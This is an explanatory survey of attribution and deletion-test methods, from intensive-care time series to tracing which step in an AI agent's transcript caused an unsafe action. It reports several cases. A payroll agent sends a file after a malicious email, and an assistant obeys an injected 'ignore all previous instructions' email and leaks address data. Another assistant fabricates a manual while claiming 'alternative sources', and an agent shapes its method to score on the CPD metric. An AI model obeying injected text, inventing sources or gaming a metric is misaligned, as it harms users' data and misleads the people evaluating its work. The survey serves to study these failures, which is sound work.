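Nobody knows which readings matter in a real patient's record, so researchers use deletion tests. The usual data come from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records. A neural network receives about 30 measurements an hour for 48 hours and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. Researchers then replace the readings that a method ranks as most important and compare the new prediction with the original. If the method is right, the prediction should change a lot.

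Replacing the readings ranked most important hardly changed the model's predictions. When Enguehard replaced the top 20% of readings with each patient's own average, about 98% of predictions stayed the same for his method and 99% for Dynamask. With zeros instead, 94% and 97.5% stayed the same. His method changed more predictions in both tests, but the choice of replacement made a bigger difference than the choice between the methods. For several older methods, deleting the supposedly most important readings even made the model slightly more confident on average.

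One reason may be that most patients survive. Deleting signs of danger can't reverse a prediction that the patient will live. Enguehard also tried masking by time alone, and found that hiding the last 12 hours reversed the prediction for every patient the model had expected to die. Yadav and Subbian saw scores from both masking methods rise as organ failure approached. A method could therefore do well on such data mainly by favouring late readings, so a fair test should include a ranking based only on how late each reading is.

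Deletion tests also differ from one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes comprehensiveness, the fall in the prediction when the top-ranked features are removed, from sufficiency, the fall when only those features are kept. When a series contains the same information twice, the two measures can disagree, as Dynamask's standard and deletion versions do. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which deals with breast scans, adds that results depend on how large the deleted pieces are, what replaces them and which class's probability the tester measures.

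Good average scores can also hide bad individual ones. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested one attribution method on 30 sales series drawn at random from 174,685. Deleting readings in order of importance damaged the forecasts much faster than deleting them at random, but the spread between series was about as large as the average advantage. If the advantages followed a bell curve, roughly one series in six would show no advantage. This matters more to someone investigating a single incident than to a retailer, who may only need the method to work on average.

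### When deletion and the planted answer disagree

Researchers can check a deletion test on artificial data against the answer they planted. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, using series of 150 readings. Each series was random noise plus one pattern at a random position: a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. Both classes contained the same pattern, but in class 1 it was either twice as strong or twice as long as in class 0. The four patterns and two kinds of difference gave eight datasets. They trained two types of network on each dataset and explained the predictions with integrated gradients, plain gradients and occlusion, which covers part of the series and measures how the prediction changes.

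The deletion test removes readings one at a time, once starting with those ranked most important and once with those ranked least important. Its score is the average gap in the model's confidence between the two orders. The score can range from −1 to 1, and is positive if removing the readings ranked most important first lowers confidence more. The planted-answer score combines precision and recall, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

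The planted answers favoured class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the deletion scores favoured class 0 in six. The table shows one of the clearest cases. One network had to distinguish a weak sine wave from a strong one, and zeros replaced the deleted readings.

| Attribution method | Planted-answer score, weak / strong wave | Deletion score, weak / strong wave |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.22 / 0.36 | 0.51 / 0.04 |
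| Integrated gradients | 0.17 / 0.26 | 0.78 / −0.07 |
| Occlusion | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.23 |

All three methods located the strong wave better than the weak one, but their deletion test scores were far better for the weak one. For individual series, the location and deletion scores were almost unrelated, with average correlations between −0.18 and 0.29 across datasets and classes.

One possible explanation is that damaging a series pushes the network towards the same class whatever the series contained. Suppose the network classifies any badly damaged series as "strong". Its confidence that a strong wave is strong then stays high whichever readings the tester removes first, so the deletion score is near zero even for a perfect ranking. A weak wave gets a high score because the damage changes the network's answer.

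The planted answers may also explain part of the disagreement. Baer and colleagues counted the whole pattern as important, but acknowledge that a network may rely on only part of it. They also used simple series with one feature each, and didn't test Dynamask or its successor. The networks were over 90% accurate on nearly all of these datasets, so poor models can't explain the disagreement. If deletion scores are this unreliable on such simple data, they are weak evidence on a hospital record.

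### TIMING and the problem of cancelling effects

Jang and colleagues found a different fault in deletion tests. Some readings raise a prediction and others lower it, so deleting both kinds at once can leave the prediction unchanged. In an invented example, a model starts from a probability of 0.50 and adds the effects of four readings to reach 0.60.

| Reading | Effect on the probability |
|---|---|
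| A | +0.30 |
| B | −0.30 |
| C | +0.05 |
| D | +0.05 |

If the tester deletes A and B together, the probability stays at 0.60, so a method that correctly ranks them highest scores zero, while one that wrongly picks C and D scores 0.10. Jang and colleagues showed how much the order of deletion matters by changing only that order for integrated gradients scores on MIMIC-III. When they ignored the sign of the scores and deleted the top 10% of readings, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same. When they deleted readings whose effects pointed in the same direction, only 85.5% stayed the same. Lower is better on this test, and this result beat all the newer masking methods in the comparison.

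Their own measure, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), deletes readings one by one and adds up the changes:

CPD = Σ |F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)|, for k from 0 to K − 1

xₖ is the series after k deletions, F gives the probability of each class, and the bars mean the total change across classes. In the example, deleting A lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.30 and deleting B returns it to 0.60, for a total change of 0.60. Deleting C and D changes it by a total of only 0.10. With two classes, CPD counts the change in both, which doubles these figures. A companion measure deletes the lowest-ranked readings first, so a smaller total is better.

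Jang and colleagues also introduced TIMING, an attribution method that modifies integrated gradients. Integrated gradients scales all readings up together, so the model never receives a series in which some readings are present and others are missing. TIMING leaves random stretches of the series at their real values and scales only the rest. It repeats this with different stretches and averages the results. Keeping whole stretches preserves short patterns, such as a heartbeat, and keeps the altered series closer to the original.

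On MIMIC-III, with 50 readings deleted, TIMING had a CPD of 0.366, integrated gradients 0.342, Enguehard's method 0.204 and Dynamask 0.052. So most of TIMING's advantage over the masking methods came from integrated gradients, a much older method. TIMING's improvement over integrated gradients was about the size of the reported error in each score, though on data from simulated boilers TIMING's score was twice that of integrated gradients.

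On Switch-Feature, however, Enguehard's method matched the planted answers with better precision and recall than TIMING, but had a lower CPD. Jang and colleagues argue that masking methods match the planted answers but explain the model less well, partly because they tend to give a score of zero to readings that lower the prediction. That is plausible, but CPD can't show whether it is true, because CPD is the measure in dispute.

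CPD has its own bias. Deleting only readings that support a prediction can drive its probability close to zero, after which further deletions can change it very little. Alternating between readings that raise and lower the probability keeps it in the middle, where every deletion can move it. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating can inflate the score, and say that methods should not use the signs of their attributions to manipulate the deletion order. CPD also adds up every change in the prediction, including any that occur because the deletions make the series look unusual.

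### An AI agent beats TIMING on its own measure

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do research by giving them the data and code from five published papers, including TIMING, without the papers' main ideas. An agent running on GPT-5, a 2025 model, made three attempts at each task, and only one of the 15 attempts beat the supplied methods. That attempt was on TIMING's task, and it also beat TIMING itself on the main score for a dataset of physical activity recordings.

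| CPD on the activity data | Average as replacement | Zero as replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's method | 0.589 | 0.525 |
| TIMING | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.448 | 0.573 |

The agent's method also starts from integrated gradients, but applies them to the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up. It adds a little noise and averages the results, smooths the scores over time, and sets negative scores to zero. It scored clearly highest when the replacement values were averages, but lower than plain integrated gradients when they were zeros. Its mean across the two columns is 0.557, slightly ahead of TIMING's 0.533.

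The agent could run the scoring program at any time, and in the winning attempt it did so 13 times, using the results to decide what to change next. Its score with averages fell from 0.231 to 0.054 before reaching 0.589. Garikaparthi and colleagues say that setting negative scores to zero "directly optimizes for the CPD metric". But Jang and colleagues introduced CPD largely to give methods credit for finding readings that lower a prediction, and the agent's method discards those scores. Because CPD rewards this, it does not reliably measure what its designers intended.

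The agent also trained two kinds of network and combined their results. CPD depends on both the ranking and how strongly the model reacts to deletions, so part of the gain could have come from explaining a more sensitive model. The winning attempt completed only one of the task's seven datasets, and it was not one of the two with planted answers. These results don't show whether the agent found a better explanation method or only a better way to score on CPD.

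Human researchers can optimise for a test too. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method for images that directly optimises deletion scores and insertion scores, the latter of which measure how quickly the prediction recovers as features return. This is reasonable if the test measures the right thing. Otherwise, a method can rank higher without explaining the model any better.

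### Inputs unlike anything the model has seen

Most of these tests can't show why a prediction changed. Models are trained on real series, and a series with a fifth of its readings replaced may resemble none of them. The prediction may have changed because the model needed the deleted information or because the input was unlike its training data. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. It affects both deletion tests and the attribution methods that use masking, so a method can score well on a test because both have the same error.

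No replacement value is neutral in general. *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) gives the example of electricity use, where a reading of zero means that an appliance is off. Researchers often rescale each series so that its average is zero, after which an appliance that is off might read −0.5. Replacing readings with zero would then make the appliance appear to be partly on.

A more careful replacement makes the altered series more realistic. Enguehard's learned replacements were one attempt, and *GRAIL* (2026) describes a generative model that redraws the removed region to fit its surroundings. But if the removed information can be inferred from the surroundings, the generator can put it back, and a region that the model relied on will look unimportant. GRAIL beat all twelve other methods in its paper's test, but the test removed regions by the same kind of redrawing that GRAIL's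 scores are meant to explain, which probably helped.

Another approach is the remove-and-retrain test, in which the tester deletes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on altered inputs, they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that the model can learn from the gaps themselves. If a method always deletes the start of the record for patients who die and the end for those who live, the new model can predict the outcome from the position of the gap. Filling the gaps with noisy estimates from neighbouring values makes them harder to detect.

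Even if the removed readings were filled in perfectly, the test would measure a new model instead of the original. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that a ranking can improve its score on this test while containing no information about how the original model decides. For example, a ranking could pick the readings that best predict death in the data. Removing them would make any new model less accurate, even if the original never used them. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out that retraining also takes a lot of computation, because every method and every deletion level needs a new model.

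The easiest precaution is to run the same test with several replacement rules and compare the results with a random ranking. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) does this with three rules and adds a reversed ranking, which should do worse than random. If a method wins under only one rule, as the agent's method did, the result may reflect the rule more than the model.

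### From series to transcripts

Random controls apply directly to agent transcripts. If an investigator deletes the malicious email from the payroll transcript and the probability of sending the file falls, this may be because the agent no longer saw the instruction, or because a tool call with no result made it cautious. Deleting a harmless supplier email in the same way helps to distinguish these explanations. If the probability falls just as far, the malicious email's score is very little evidence that its instruction caused the agent to send the file.

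Effects can also cancel in a transcript, for instance if an investigator deletes both the malicious email and a company rule against sending the file. The investigator should therefore record separately whether each step made the unsafe action more or less likely. The steps just before an unsafe action will often score highly simply because they describe what the agent is about to do, so ranking steps by position is a useful control here too.

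Experimenters can also plant answers in agent transcripts. For example, they can put a malicious instruction to send a file in an email and run the agent many times with and without it. If the agent sends the file equally often in both cases, the instruction wasn't a cause. The series tests have no equally direct way to confirm that a network uses the planted pattern.

Retraining doesn't transfer well to agent transcripts. Training a large language model again without certain kinds of steps would cost far too much for one investigation, and the new model's behavior wouldn't explain what the original did. Realistic replacements are also harder to write for transcripts than for numerical series, because a plausible replacement email can introduce new reasons to send or withhold the file.

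The scores themselves don't carry over. None of these tests includes a reading that the model produced in response to an earlier one, as the payroll agent produced its plan, so finding every planted reading would show only that a method can measure direct effects.

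## What masking can and cannot identify when steps depend on each other

An agent writes many of its steps in response to earlier ones, so masking one step leaves its effects on later steps in the transcript. A few small examples show how much this can distort the scores.

### Masking the email leaves the plan in place

In one version of the payroll case, writing the plan and opening the file count as one step. With the whole record present, the agent sends the file next with probability 0.97, and masking only the malicious email lowers this to 0.92. If the investigator instead removes the email and reruns the agent from that point, it sends the file in only 2 of 100 runs, both times mistaking it for a supplier list.

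The mask measures a direct effect of 0.05, and the rerun a total effect of 0.95. An engineer who wants to remove suspicious text from the record just before the agent acts needs the direct effect. Here, that filter would have prevented very little, because the agent already had its plan by then. A company that wants to know whether it would still have lost its payroll data without the email needs the total effect.

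The total effect can't be calculated from the masked scores alone. Suppose another agent has the same scores of 0.97 and 0.92, but even without the email, something else in its record would have led it to write the same plan in 90 runs out of 100. The rerun would give 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.83, so the total effect would be only 0.97 − 0.83 = 0.14.

An investigator could try to fill this gap by masking the email and measuring how likely the recorded plan then is. That tests the link from email to plan, but only for the plan's exact wording. If the plan quotes the outside address, its likelihood will fall sharply without the email, even if the agent would have written a different plan to send the file.

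### Direct and indirect effects in numbers

The standard definitions come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) sets them out. The controlled direct effect is the effect of the cause when the intermediate step is held at a chosen value. For the natural direct effect, the step is held at whatever it would have been without the cause. The natural indirect effect is the effect of changing the intermediate step to what it would have been with the cause, while the cause itself stays absent.

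Suppose the agent writes the plan in 40 of every 100 runs in which it reads the email, and never otherwise. After reading the email, it sends the file in 97 of every 100 runs with the plan and 2 of every 100 without it. The rate without the plan is the same if it hasn't read the email. Its overall rate of sending the file after reading the email is then 0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.40.

| Effect of the email | Calculation | Result |
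|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.40 − 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Controlled direct, with the plan | 0.97 − 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Controlled direct, without the plan | 0.02 − 0.02 | 0 |
| Natural direct | 0.02 − 0.02 | 0 |
| Natural indirect | (0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.02) − 0.02 | 0.36 |

The total effect is 0.38 here instead of 0.95 because it covers fresh runs as well as the recorded one. The natural direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.36 because the email has a direct effect only when the plan is also present. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), an earlier paper with the same main title, states that the total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. The reverse change here is removing the email while leaving the plans as they were, which lowers the average from 0.40 to 0.38, a direct effect of −0.02. The total effect is therefore 0.36 − (−0.02) = 0.38.

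Masking a finished record makes this reverse change. An investigator can therefore subtract the masking effect from the total effect to find how much of the effect went through the plan, but both figures must cover the same runs. Here the total effect of 0.38 is an average over runs, while the masking effect of 0.05 comes from the one recorded run, so subtracting them to get 0.33 would be wrong.

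The agent's actions also change things outside the transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that editing what the agent sees without changing its environment targets a controlled direct effect. If the payroll agent has already copied the file to a shared folder, masking that step removes it from what the agent sees, but the copy is still in the folder. That mismatch might never occur in a real run. They cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs, as evidence that the environment matters. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the code was reset to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code from earlier repairs.

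### Revealing the record one step at a time

Incremental attribution avoids showing the model a plan without the email that prompted it. Qian and colleagues score step i by its gain:

gᵢ = log p(a | steps 1 to i) − log p(a | steps 1 to i − 1)

Here a is the recorded target action. The formula measures neither the direct nor the total effect, because p is the probability that the model takes this action immediately after step i. An agent that has just read the email may well send the file eventually, but it would rarely attach a file that it hasn't opened yet. Here is an invented example:

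| Record shown up to | Probability of sending next | Gain in probability | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inbox | 0.000001 | | |
| The email | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| The plan | 0.30 | 0.30 | 5.7 |
| The opened file | 0.97 | 0.67 | 1.2 |

Opening the file has the largest gain in probability, and the email has almost none. But the email ranks first in log probability, because it makes the action a thousand times more likely. The log ranking matches most people's intuition, but it could arise for a poor reason. The exact text of the action contains the outside address, so the first step that mentions the address may get a large gain even if that step is only a harmless contact list.

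### Two emails that ask for the same thing

Suppose the inbox contains two malicious emails, and the agent sends the file with probability 0.95 if it reads at least one of them and 0.05 if it reads neither. Leave-one-out removes one email at a time, and the probability stays at 0.95 each time, so both emails get a score of 0. Removing both would lower the probability by 0.90.

The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the emails could arrive. Whichever comes first adds 0.90 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.45. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how leave-one-out fails in the same way for teams where every agent has a clone, because the clone of a removed agent still does the work. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), on choosing passages for a model to read, also reports that leave-one-out fails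 under redundancy.

This is probably common in transcripts, because agents repeat what they read. The plan restates the email's request, and the tool call restates the plan. Each copy can then make the others look unnecessary.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated text should score low, because crediting every copy creates a false impression that many independent sources agreed. The paper's score, RISE, credits a piece of text only for information about the output that the rest of the text doesn't provide. In the paper's example, two people give a traveller the same directions, and the first should get most of the credit. But under the paper's theory, two exact copies each score zero. The paper also states that adding redundant text leaves existing scores unchanged, but adding an exact copy would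 reduce the original's score to zero if it had been higher. Giving both copies zero is a serious weakness for incident analysis, because an attacker could hide an instruction's influence by sending it twice.

### Two emails that work only together

Suppose one email asks the agent to send the payroll file to the company's auditor, and another gives the auditor a new address outside the company. The agent sends the file to that address with probability 0.90 if it reads both, and 0.05 otherwise. Removing either email lowers the probability by 0.85, which is its leave-one-out score. The two scores add up to 1.70, twice the emails' combined effect. Shapley values split the 0.85 equally, giving each email 0.425.

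Each leave-one-out score is correct on its own, since blocking either email would have prevented most of the harm, but the scores are not shares of the blame. Shah makes the same argument for shared credit, and estimates Shapley values by rerunning the agent instead of masking its transcript.

The Shapley values have the opposite weakness. They are almost the same for the redundant emails (0.45 each) and the joint ones (0.425 each), although an engineer would need to block both redundant emails but only one of the joint ones. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a similar result for two identical models, where each gets half the credit even though the other could replace it completely.

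An investigator can tell the cases apart by testing all four combinations of the two emails. The investigator adds the probabilities with both emails and with neither, then subtracts the two probabilities with only one. The result is −0.90 for the redundant emails and +0.85 for the joint ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an index that extends this calculation to larger groups.

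Qian and colleagues combine two tests when they score individual sentences. "Drop" is the fall in the action's log-likelihood when they remove the sentence. "Hold" is the log-likelihood given the sentence alone, minus the log-likelihood given the full text. When they add the two, the full text cancels out, which leaves

log p(a | the sentence alone) − log p(a | everything except the sentence)

If each email in the two examples were a single sentence, this combined score would be zero for every email. An irrelevant sentence would score about −2.9, because the action is unlikely given that sentence alone and likely given the rest. The combined score therefore ranks the malicious sentences above harmless ones in both examples, whereas leave-one-out can't for the redundant pair. But computing it requires running the model on one sentence with no surrounding conversation, which is a very unusual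 input.

### What Shapley values assume about order

Shapley values are the only way of dividing credit among steps that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the total effect, a step that never changes the result gets zero, two steps that always have the same effect get equal credit, and if the outcome is the sum of two scores, each step's credit is the sum of its credits for the two. None of these conditions requires the combinations of steps to be realistic.

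The five steps before the sending in the original payroll record form 32 combinations, but only 6 of these, including the empty one, match the beginning of the recorded run. Some of the others are plausible, but many contain a consequence without its cause, such as a plan that quotes an email the agent never read. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives a similar example from census data, where mixing two people's records can produce a husband who has never married. A language model may respond strangely to a record with a missing cause, and the Shapley value includes that response in its average.

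*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) lets the missing features change in response to the ones that are present. In its example, the season affects the temperature, which affects how many bicycles people rent. If the prediction model uses only the temperature, masking gives the season no credit for its indirect effect. For an agent, the paper's approach means letting it write a new plan whenever the recorded one is missing. The next table applies both approaches to the email and the plan from the earlier example.

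| Steps kept | Chance of sending with masking | Chance if the agent writes any missing plan |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Email only | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Plan only | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Masking gives the email a Shapley value of 0.025 and the plan 0.925. If the agent instead writes the missing plans, the email gets 0.215 and the plan 0.735. The total is 0.95 in both cases, but the email's share rises almost ninefold.

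The second approach still includes one unnatural combination, the plan without the email. Frye and colleagues avoid such combinations by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. A transcript has only one chronological order, so each step's credit is what it adds to the steps before it. The email gets 0.38 and the plan gets 0.57. Incremental attribution follows the same rule, but it prompts the agent for the target action immediately instead of letting the agent continue.

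A fixed order creates its own problem with the pairs of emails:

| Method | Redundant emails (first / second) | Joint emails (first / second) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 / 0 | 0.85 / 0.85 |
| Shapley | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.425 / 0.425 |
| Chronological order | 0.90 / 0 | 0 / 0.85 |

Chronological order gives all the credit to the first of two redundant emails, but to the second if the action requires both. Swapping the emails would therefore move the blame to the other one, even if the agent behaved identically. Frye and colleagues found the same pattern as with redundant emails in recordings of brain activity with 178 readings each. The chronological credits fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 readings, while ordinary Shapley values stayed fairly even. They consider this an advantage because the later readings added little new information. Heskes and colleagues object that declaring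 an order between two features can change their credits even if neither affects the other. *cc-Shapley* (2026) adds that chronological credits behave inconsistently when the thing being predicted causes a feature, as a disease causes a symptom. That problem shouldn't arise here, because every step comes before the target action.

Fixing the order in the other direction is sometimes right. Frye and colleagues describe a simulated university that admitted more men than women only because more women applied to its competitive department. To find out whether the admissions model itself discriminated, they measured what gender added once the department was known, and found that it added nothing. An investigator needs to measure the same kind of direct effect to find out whether an email influenced an agent's action beyond what the agent's own plan explains.

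### Which of two sufficient causes was the actual one?

Philosophers and lawyers have long studied outcomes with more than one sufficient cause. Under the usual legal test, an event is a cause of harm only if the harm would not have happened but for that event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If either alone was enough to start the fire, neither counts as a cause under this test, and the same is true of each redundant email.

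Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition lets the investigator imagine a change in the other event. If the arsonist had dropped no match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause, and so does the match. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this as dependence "under certain contingencies". Halpern's 2015 version is stricter, because the investigator may hold other facts only at the values they actually had. Under this version, the lightning and the match together are a cause, and each alone is only part of one. If the fire had needed both, each would be a cause by itself. The 2015 definition therefore distinguishes the two cases that Shapley values nearly merge.

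Holding facts fixed also handles a backup cause that never took effect. In Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If we remove Suzy's throw but hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No similar argument works for Billy's throw. Now suppose the payroll agent reads two malicious emails and cites only the first in its plan. If an investigator removes the first email, the agent might obey the second instead. But if the investigator also holds fixed the fact that the agent never acted on the second email, the file stays where it is, so the first email is the cause.

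A mask holds every other recorded step fixed, which is only one of the choices Halpern's definition allows. If changing the email alone stops the sending, the email is a cause under the definition. If the sending still happens, the email may still be a cause, because holding fewer steps fixed might reveal an effect. In the payroll case, for example, the investigator has to let the plan change. The definition also assumes that the inputs fully determine the outcome, so applying it to a language model means fixing the random draws or accepting an answer in probabilities. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one.

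*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) cites Halpern and Pearl as the inspiration for its test of failed agent runs. The test proposes three corrections to a step and calls the step responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. To find out, it reruns the later steps where a program can execute them and otherwise uses a model to predict the outcome. This is closer to the but-for test than to Halpern and Pearl's full definition of causation. If either of two errors was enough to cause the failure, the run still fails when only one is corrected, so the test finds neither responsible. Testing pairs of steps would fix this, but a run of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs.

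Taking the best of three attempts can also make a step look responsible by chance. If a rerun has a 7% chance of avoiding the harm regardless of the correction, three attempts have about a 20% chance of implicating an irrelevant step.

### What to put in the gap

All these calculations treat a step as either present or absent, but the investigator has to edit text, and each kind of edit removes something different.

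| Edit to the malicious email | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The whole message, including any sign that it arrived | A shorter record, possibly with a reply to nothing |
| Neutral placeholder | The content | The message's place and sender, and perhaps a hint that something is missing |
| Paraphrase | The exact wording | The request and its details |
| Summary | Some details, such as the address | The main request, perhaps with a new emphasis |

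Comparing edits can narrow down the cause. If deleting the email lowers the chance of sending but paraphrasing it doesn't, the agent probably responded to the request rather than its exact wording. If replacing the email with a summary that omits the address also lowers the chance, the address may have been necessary. A paraphrase that has no effect doesn't by itself show whether the email mattered.

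Deletion can break the format of the conversation, since some systems expect user and assistant messages to alternate, or every tool call to have a result. Chen and colleagues use plain deletion, but they delete each tool call together with its result, so no call is left without one. Qian and colleagues separate the call from its result, so some of the partial records in their method end with a tool call, and the model has to score another action without that call's result.

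A placeholder should keep the original speaker's role, because models can respond very differently to the same words from another source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues that presented identical wrong claims as the model's own thoughts or as messages from a user, a tool or a memory. Changing the source raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points. They also cite a study by Jiayuan Liu and colleagues of games in which players choose whether to cooperate. Replacing 78 of 80 past rounds with invented cooperative ones raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. Those rounds were meant to encourage cooperation, but a placeholder that an investigator considers neutral could influence the agent in a similar way.

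The replacement also determines how credit is divided. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the comparison sets both to 0, each input gets half the credit. If it keeps the first at 1 and sets only the second to 0, the second gets all of it. Likewise, if the investigator replaces the first auditor email with a summary that still asks for the payroll file, the request remains in the transcript, and the second email will get nearly all the credit.

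### What the arithmetic leaves open

The scores for the redundant and joint emails follow from the stated probabilities, and so does the conclusion that masked scores for the final action can't determine a total effect. These results hold for any model that produced those probabilities, and better annotation wouldn't change them.

Experiments are needed to find out how often real runs look like the examples. Two malicious emails may persuade an agent more strongly than one, and leave-one-out would then give each a small positive score instead of zero. Chen and colleagues found that masking was less accurate when the root cause was further from the action. This could be because intermediate steps carry the effect, or because there are more steps to choose from.

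An experimenter could plant two instructions in emails, run the agent with both, with each alone, and with neither, and then mask those emails in the finished transcripts. Comparing the results would show how much of each instruction's total effect masking misses. Repeating the masking with different replacement text would show whether that amount depends on the replacement.

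## Masking tested on annotated unsafe trajectories

The most direct tests of masking on agents compare the step a method ranks first with the step annotators marked as the cause. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies. One covers eight constructed runs in detail, and the other covers 1,351 labelled runs, 532 of which contain an unsafe action. In those 532 runs, the better of two methods ranked the labelled cause first about 54% of the time. The other did slightly worse than always choosing the step just before the unsafe action.

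### First the step, then the sentence

A long email can contain one malicious sentence among thirty harmless ones, so knowing that the email caused an action may not be enough. Qian and colleagues therefore rank the steps by incremental attribution, then score each sentence in the highest-ranked steps by adding its drop and hold.

For the sentence scores, they cut the record off right after the chosen step. Suppose they have chosen the payroll email, and the model gives sending the file a likelihood of 0.02 at that point. Two of the email's sentences might then score as follows:

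| Sentence | Likelihood without it | Likelihood given it alone | Drop | Hold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request for the payroll file | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 4.6 | −3.0 | 1.6 |
| A polite greeting | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 0 | −7.6 | −7.6 |

Cutting off the record removes the plan that the agent wrote after reading the email, so the plan can't keep the likelihood high once the request is gone. But the sentence scores, like the step scores, then measure only the chance that the agent sends the file immediately. The sentence stage also can't correct a mistake in the step stage, because it skips steps that ranked low.

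### Eight constructed cases

Qian and colleagues generated eight runs with Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, and used the same model to compute the likelihoods. They designed seven of the tasks and took the eighth from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. The agent behaved acceptably in four runs and did something questionable in the other four.

In the case most like the payroll example, a user asks a personal assistant to read the latest email about a project. The email contains an injected instruction to ignore all previous instructions and send private address data to an outsider, and the assistant obeys. The email scored highest among the steps, and the injected instruction scored highest among the sentences in the email.

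Other cases had no attacker. A financial adviser told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The top-ranked step was an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had helped to earn $800. In another run, a research assistant failed to find a report but wrote a training manual about it anyway, claiming to have used "alternative sources". The top-ranked step was the user's request, which described the report's findings in detail. This suggests that the assistant made up the manual from the request.

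In two cases, however, the top-ranked step was the agent's response to the user's message rather than the message itself. When a delivery agent redirected a parcel to the garage after the user reported a rainstorm, the top-ranked step was the agent's memory update. When a fitness coach recommended gentle exercises because of the user's knee injury, it was the coach's earlier reply about the injury. Both rankings are reasonable, but an annotator looking for the source would have marked the user's message and counted them as errors.

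The top-ranked step was also one of the first four steps in all eight cases. This may be because the runs are short, but incremental attribution on a logarithmic scale tends to favour early steps. A rise in likelihood from 0.0001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.01 to 1, and likelihoods that small mostly occur near the start of a run.

The payroll email ranks above the plan only when gains are measured in log-likelihood. If the probability of sending the file next is 0.0001 before the email, 0.02 after it and 0.60 after the plan, the email raises the log-likelihood more (by 5.3, against 3.4 for the plan), but the plan raises the probability more (by 0.58, against 0.02 for the email).

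Even the logarithmic ranking is sensitive to small absolute changes in the starting likelihood. If that likelihood were 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the email's gain would fall to 3.0 and the plan would rank first on both scales. An investigator would need to observe thousands of runs to tell those two values apart, and the difference would hardly matter to anyone using the agent. Qian and colleagues suggest that other measures could replace the likelihood, such as how close the record and the action are in meaning, but leave this to future work.

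### The comparison of sentence scores

To compare ways of scoring sentences, Qian and colleagues asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and counted only those that all five marked. One method they compared, ContextCite, removes many random sets of sentences and fits a simple formula to the resulting likelihoods, much as TimeSHAP does with account events.

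| Method | Top sentence is a marked one | At least one of the top three is marked |
|---|---|---|
| Drop plus hold | 0.9375 | 1.00 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.8125 | 0.9375 |
| ContextCite | 0.8125 | 0.9375 |

A method based on gradients ran out of memory on the longer cases, which makes its results hard to compare with the others.

All of these scores are multiples of 1/16, so the test probably covered 16 steps, of which drop plus hold got 15 right and leave-one-out got 13. If the methods disagreed on only two steps, there would be a 50% chance of one method getting both right even if the methods were equally good.

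The high scores are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Sentences that five people all mark are likely to be the obvious ones, and an explicit order to send private data stands out from ordinary text however the method works. The comparison includes no random ranking, which could score quite well on steps with few sentences. More importantly, the test starts after the step stage has already selected the steps. Qian and colleagues judged that selection only by reading the eight cases, so they didn't measure how often incremental attribution finds the right step.

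### A larger set of labelled runs

Chen and colleagues supplied that number in August 2026, using runs collected from three existing sets of agent tests. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in the data returned by an agent's tools. Agent3Sigma Stage spreads its attacks over longer conversations. Agent3Sigma Canary gives agents real tools and files, and changes persist during the run. Besides the 532 unsafe actions, the collection has 409 actions that served the user's task and 410 refusals to do something unsafe.

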